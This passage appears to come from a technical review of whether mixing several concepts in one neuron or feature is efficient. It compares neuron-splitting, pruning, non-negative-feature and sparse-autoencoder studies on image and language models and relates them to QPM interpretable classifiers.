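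Capacity also fails to measure something important, because random splits scored almost as well on it but had much lower accuracy in the example above. A neuron can detect a group only if it reads all four of the group's inputs. The paper's approximation predicts that randomly splitting each neuron in two makes cases where one neuron reads two complete groups 128 times rarer. But with only eight original neurons, it also implies that about three of the eight groups would have no neuron that reads all their inputs.

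### Smaller gains on photographs

For photographs, Kong and colleagues mostly used descriptions from CLIP as inputs. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100. In the third column, each copy receives a random selection of the original neuron's inputs, so copies can share inputs. In the last column, the inputs are divided at random among the copies, with none shared.

| Neurons before splitting | Unsplit | Split, overlapping inputs | Split, separate inputs |
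|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 64.8% | 65.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| 64 | 78.6% | 78.1% | 78.8% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.1% | 79.4% |

The gain is large in very narrow networks and almost disappears in wide ones. Kong and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from separating the inputs and not from adding neurons alone. This is consistent with the results for wider networks, where overlapping inputs gave lower accuracy than no split. With eight neurons, though, overlapping inputs provided 7.0 of the 8.0 points gained, so most of the improvement came from having more neurons with fewer inputs each.

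Even the remaining difference of about one point may not be due to interference, because the version with overlapping inputs also loses information. When two copies each receive a random half of the inputs, about a quarter of the inputs reach neither.

Kong and colleagues tried to keep related inputs together by grouping them according to the unsplit network's weights, but random splits did about as well on CIFAR-100. They suggest that their method probably failed to find the real concepts. The photograph results therefore don't show that each new neuron stands for one concept.

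Some of the largest gains came from networks that had hardly learned anything. When Kong and colleagues trained an image network together with a four-neuron classifier, the unsplit version stayed at 1.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, the same as guessing among 100 classes. Splitting raised accuracy to between 27% and 31%. This rescued a failed training run, but it is weak evidence about whether mixed features are efficient in a network that trains well.

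The benefit also grows with the number of classes. With ten neurons, splitting by related inputs raised accuracy by 0.9 points for 40 classes and by 5.8 points for 100. With 25 neurons and 100 classes, the gain was only 0.8 points. That setting has four classes per neuron, the same ratio as a QPM with 50 features for 200 bird species.

Doubling a QPM's features from 50 to 100 is roughly the same change as widening Kong and colleagues' networks, because a QPM with five features per class would still have 1,000 connections to the bird species. The small gains in the wider networks are consistent with how little QPMs gained from more than 50 features, although the QPM paper didn't measure whether the additional features were less mixed.

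### Entangled neurons in language models

Some of the same researchers explored a forerunner of neuron splitting in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* (Sawmya, Kong and colleagues, 2024). They studied how *pruning*, which sets many weights to zero to save computation, affects language models. They looked for neurons that give very different outputs for similar inputs, and called these neurons entangled.

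These neurons are found by comparing the distribution of each neuron's outputs with a bell curve. The *Wasserstein distance* between the two is the average amount the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is small for most neurons but large for a small group in each layer. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* examines the same kind of neuron in newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

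In Llama-3-8B, Sawmya and colleagues pruned weights from only 3% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer. The model's performance fell far more when they chose the most entangled neurons than when they chose neurons at random. Removing at least 95% of the chosen neurons' weights made performance collapse only when those neurons were the entangled ones.

They then sorted the inputs into 16 groups and gave each group its own pruned copy of the neurons, without retraining. This recovered much of the lost performance and helped entangled neurons more than random ones. In one example from Llama-2-7B with 90% of weights removed, the improvement over ordinary pruning was 77% for an entangled neuron and 18% for a random one.

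These results don't show that the original mixing was wasteful. The 16 copies repair damage from pruning, and if each keeps 10% of the weights, together they store 1.6 times as many as the original neuron. If anything, the damage suggests that the mixing was efficient, because a neuron that can't lose many weights was probably using them well.

The distance is also a doubtful measure of how many concepts a neuron responds to. A neuron that is on for half of its inputs and off for the rest has a distance of about 0.54 from a bell curve, even if it responds to a single concept. The entangled neuron in the Llama-2-7B example had a similar distance, 0.52. QPM features are mostly either on or off, so this measure couldn't separate the features that stand for several concepts from those that stand for one.

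### The same number of features, with and without mixing

Zhang, Wang and colleagues come closer to a comparison at equal size in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025). They first train a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, without labels, to give similar descriptions to two altered versions of the same picture. They then freeze the network and train only a last layer to name the classes.

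The features were separated either by setting negative feature values to zero during the first stage or by adding a sparse autoencoder after it. Setting negative values to zero adds no features or weights, so it provides the cleaner comparison. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, when some of the labels used to train the last layer are wrong.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative features |
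|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 63.3% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| 30% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 63.8% |
| 60% | 54.9% | 58.6% | 60.8% |
| 90% | 34.5% | 45.7% | 48.1% |

Learning is still possible with 90% wrong labels because the mistakes are spread over the other 99 classes. Each wrong class gets less than 1% of the labels, while the true class keeps 10%.

With correct labels, non-negative features did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet-100 but lowered it from 54.6% to 52.8% on CIFAR-100. The autoencoder lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on ImageNet-100 and 0.1 points on CIFAR-100. These losses were small, and separating features clearly improved accuracy when the labels were unreliable.

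Non-negative features also helped when the test pictures differed from the training pictures. With strong random noise added to the pictures, accuracy was 28.9% for ordinary features and 33.3% for non-negative ones. On sketches of the same kinds of object, accuracy was 23.5% for ordinary features and 25.2% for non-negative ones. These gains are smaller than those for wrong labels, but accuracy improved in every test of this kind.

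In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the whole network further on only 10% of the labelled pictures. Keeping the features non-negative raised accuracy on new pictures by 3.9 percentage points but lowered it on the training pictures. This fits the wording of the MonoQPM claim surprisingly well, because mixed features could be an efficient solution to the training problem and still do worse on new pictures. Ten percent of ImageNet-100 is about 130 pictures per class, more than four times as many as CUB-2011 has for each bird species.

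It is less clear that the benefit comes from features having one meaning. Zhang and colleagues measure this by the share of pictures activating a feature that belong to its most common class. On ImageNet-100, this share was about 1% for ordinary features, 7% with the autoencoder and 12% for non-negative features. But a feature that responds only to white plumage would score about 8% if its pictures were split equally among 12 species, even though it has one meaning, while a feature for a single species would score 100%.

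The measure therefore favours class detectors, which a QPM is meant to avoid. Setting negative values to zero also leaves fewer features active at once, which may help the last layer ignore wrong labels regardless of what those features mean. The experiments don't separate these two effects.

The same difficulty applies to a smaller test on a language model. Zhang and colleagues added a similar non-negative constraint when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to judge whether film reviews were positive. Accuracy rose from 92.8% to 94.8%, but they counted how many internal values were zero without measuring how many concepts each value stood for.

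### Evidence that separation costs accuracy

The belief that separating features lowers accuracy comes partly from work on sparse autoencoders. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gao and colleagues in which autoencoders made a language model's features more monosemantic but worsened its performance on prediction tasks. They also cite Cunningham and colleagues, who found that more monosemantic features had less expressive power.

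This is evidence that separating features lowers performance, but an autoencoder's features may do worse for other reasons. An autoencoder only approximates the activity it was trained on, and the later layers of the language model learned to use the original activity. When Zhang and colleagues trained a new last layer on the autoencoder's features, accuracy fell by less than one point. Some of the drop in language models' performance may therefore come from errors in the autoencoder's approximation.

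Autoencoders don't separate concepts completely either. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025), Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues compared the language model Gemma-2-2B with autoencoders trained on its activity. For each of four parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, they took the 80 features with the highest average activity. About 38% of the model's own top features were common to all four. The figure was 18% for an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, and lower still for one with about 65,000.

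More features therefore allowed more separation, as we would expect if a shortage of room causes some of the mixing. But features common to four parts of speech may respond to something all four share, so the remaining 18% aren't necessarily mixtures of unrelated concepts.

The clearest evidence in favour of mixing comes from an artificial task. Zhang and colleagues used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues to store 40 concepts in 20 numbers, then trained a classifier to identify the strongest concept in each example. The classifier was more accurate with mixed features on clean data, because separate features could store only 20 of the 40 concepts. It was more accurate with separate features when the labels or inputs were noisy.

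They also tried to prove why noise reverses the order, using two concepts, x₁ and x₂, and a single number. The separate feature is x₁, the mixed one is x₁ − x₂, and the task is to say which concept is stronger. Their measure of how well a feature separates the two answers is

J = (difference between the averages) / (spread for the first answer × spread for the second).

On clean data, J is 6.2 for the separate feature and 10.2 for the mixed one. Once at least 25% of the labels are wrong, the separate feature has the higher J.

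This proof is weaker than it looks, because J depends on the feature's units. If every value of a feature doubles, J halves, although a classifier could undo the change by halving one weight. Taking the square root of the denominator removes this dependence. The mixed feature then scores better at every noise rate below 50%, for example 0.88 against 0.65 when a quarter of the labels are wrong. The simulated accuracies don't depend on J, so they are still evidence that separate features can give higher accuracy when labels are noisy, but the proof doesn't explain them.

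A QPM couldn't use x₁ − x₂ anyway, because its classes can't give a feature negative weight. Still, the example shows that separating features can reduce accuracy when there are too few of them, because some concepts must be left out.

### What each comparison kept the same

Another way to avoid losing concepts is to add parts to the model. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* uses sparse autoencoders to find sub-concepts, such as "contains onions" within "contains vegetables", then uses them as labels to train a new model that learns both levels. The paper reports that the new model's accuracy is competitive with existing methods and rises when a person corrects its mistakes about concepts.

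This shows that a more detailed description doesn't have to make predictions less accurate. But the new model has extra parts for the narrower concepts and learns from extra labels, so the result doesn't show whether the original description used its size efficiently.

The studies differ in most of the respects that matter for the claim about efficiency:

| Comparison | Neurons or features | Weights | Further training | Accuracy on clean data |
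|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong | Two or four times as many | Same | Equal for both networks | Higher, mainly in narrow networks |
| Sawmya | 16 pruned copies | More than one pruned copy | None | Recovers losses from pruning |
| Zhang, non-negative | Same | Same | Separate first stage | Same or 1.8 points lower |
| Zhang, autoencoder | Autoencoder's features | More | Autoencoder and last layer | 0.1 to 0.7 points lower |
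| Concept splitting | More concepts | More | New model | Competitive |

Only the logic task clearly shows waste, because its unsplit network had enough neurons and weights to solve the task perfectly without mixing. The photograph results for narrow networks mainly show that more neurons help, even when the total number of weights is fixed. In the pruned language models, the additional copies also add weights.

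Zhang and colleagues' non-negative features suggest that mixing can be unnecessary in an ordinary network. With the same number of features, they did not lower accuracy on ImageNet-100, and they improved it when labels were unreliable or examples were few. But a QPM has only 50 features, far fewer than such a network. If that is too few to give each concept it needs its own feature, the QPM may behave more like the toy model with 40 concepts, in which mixing improved accuracy on clean data.
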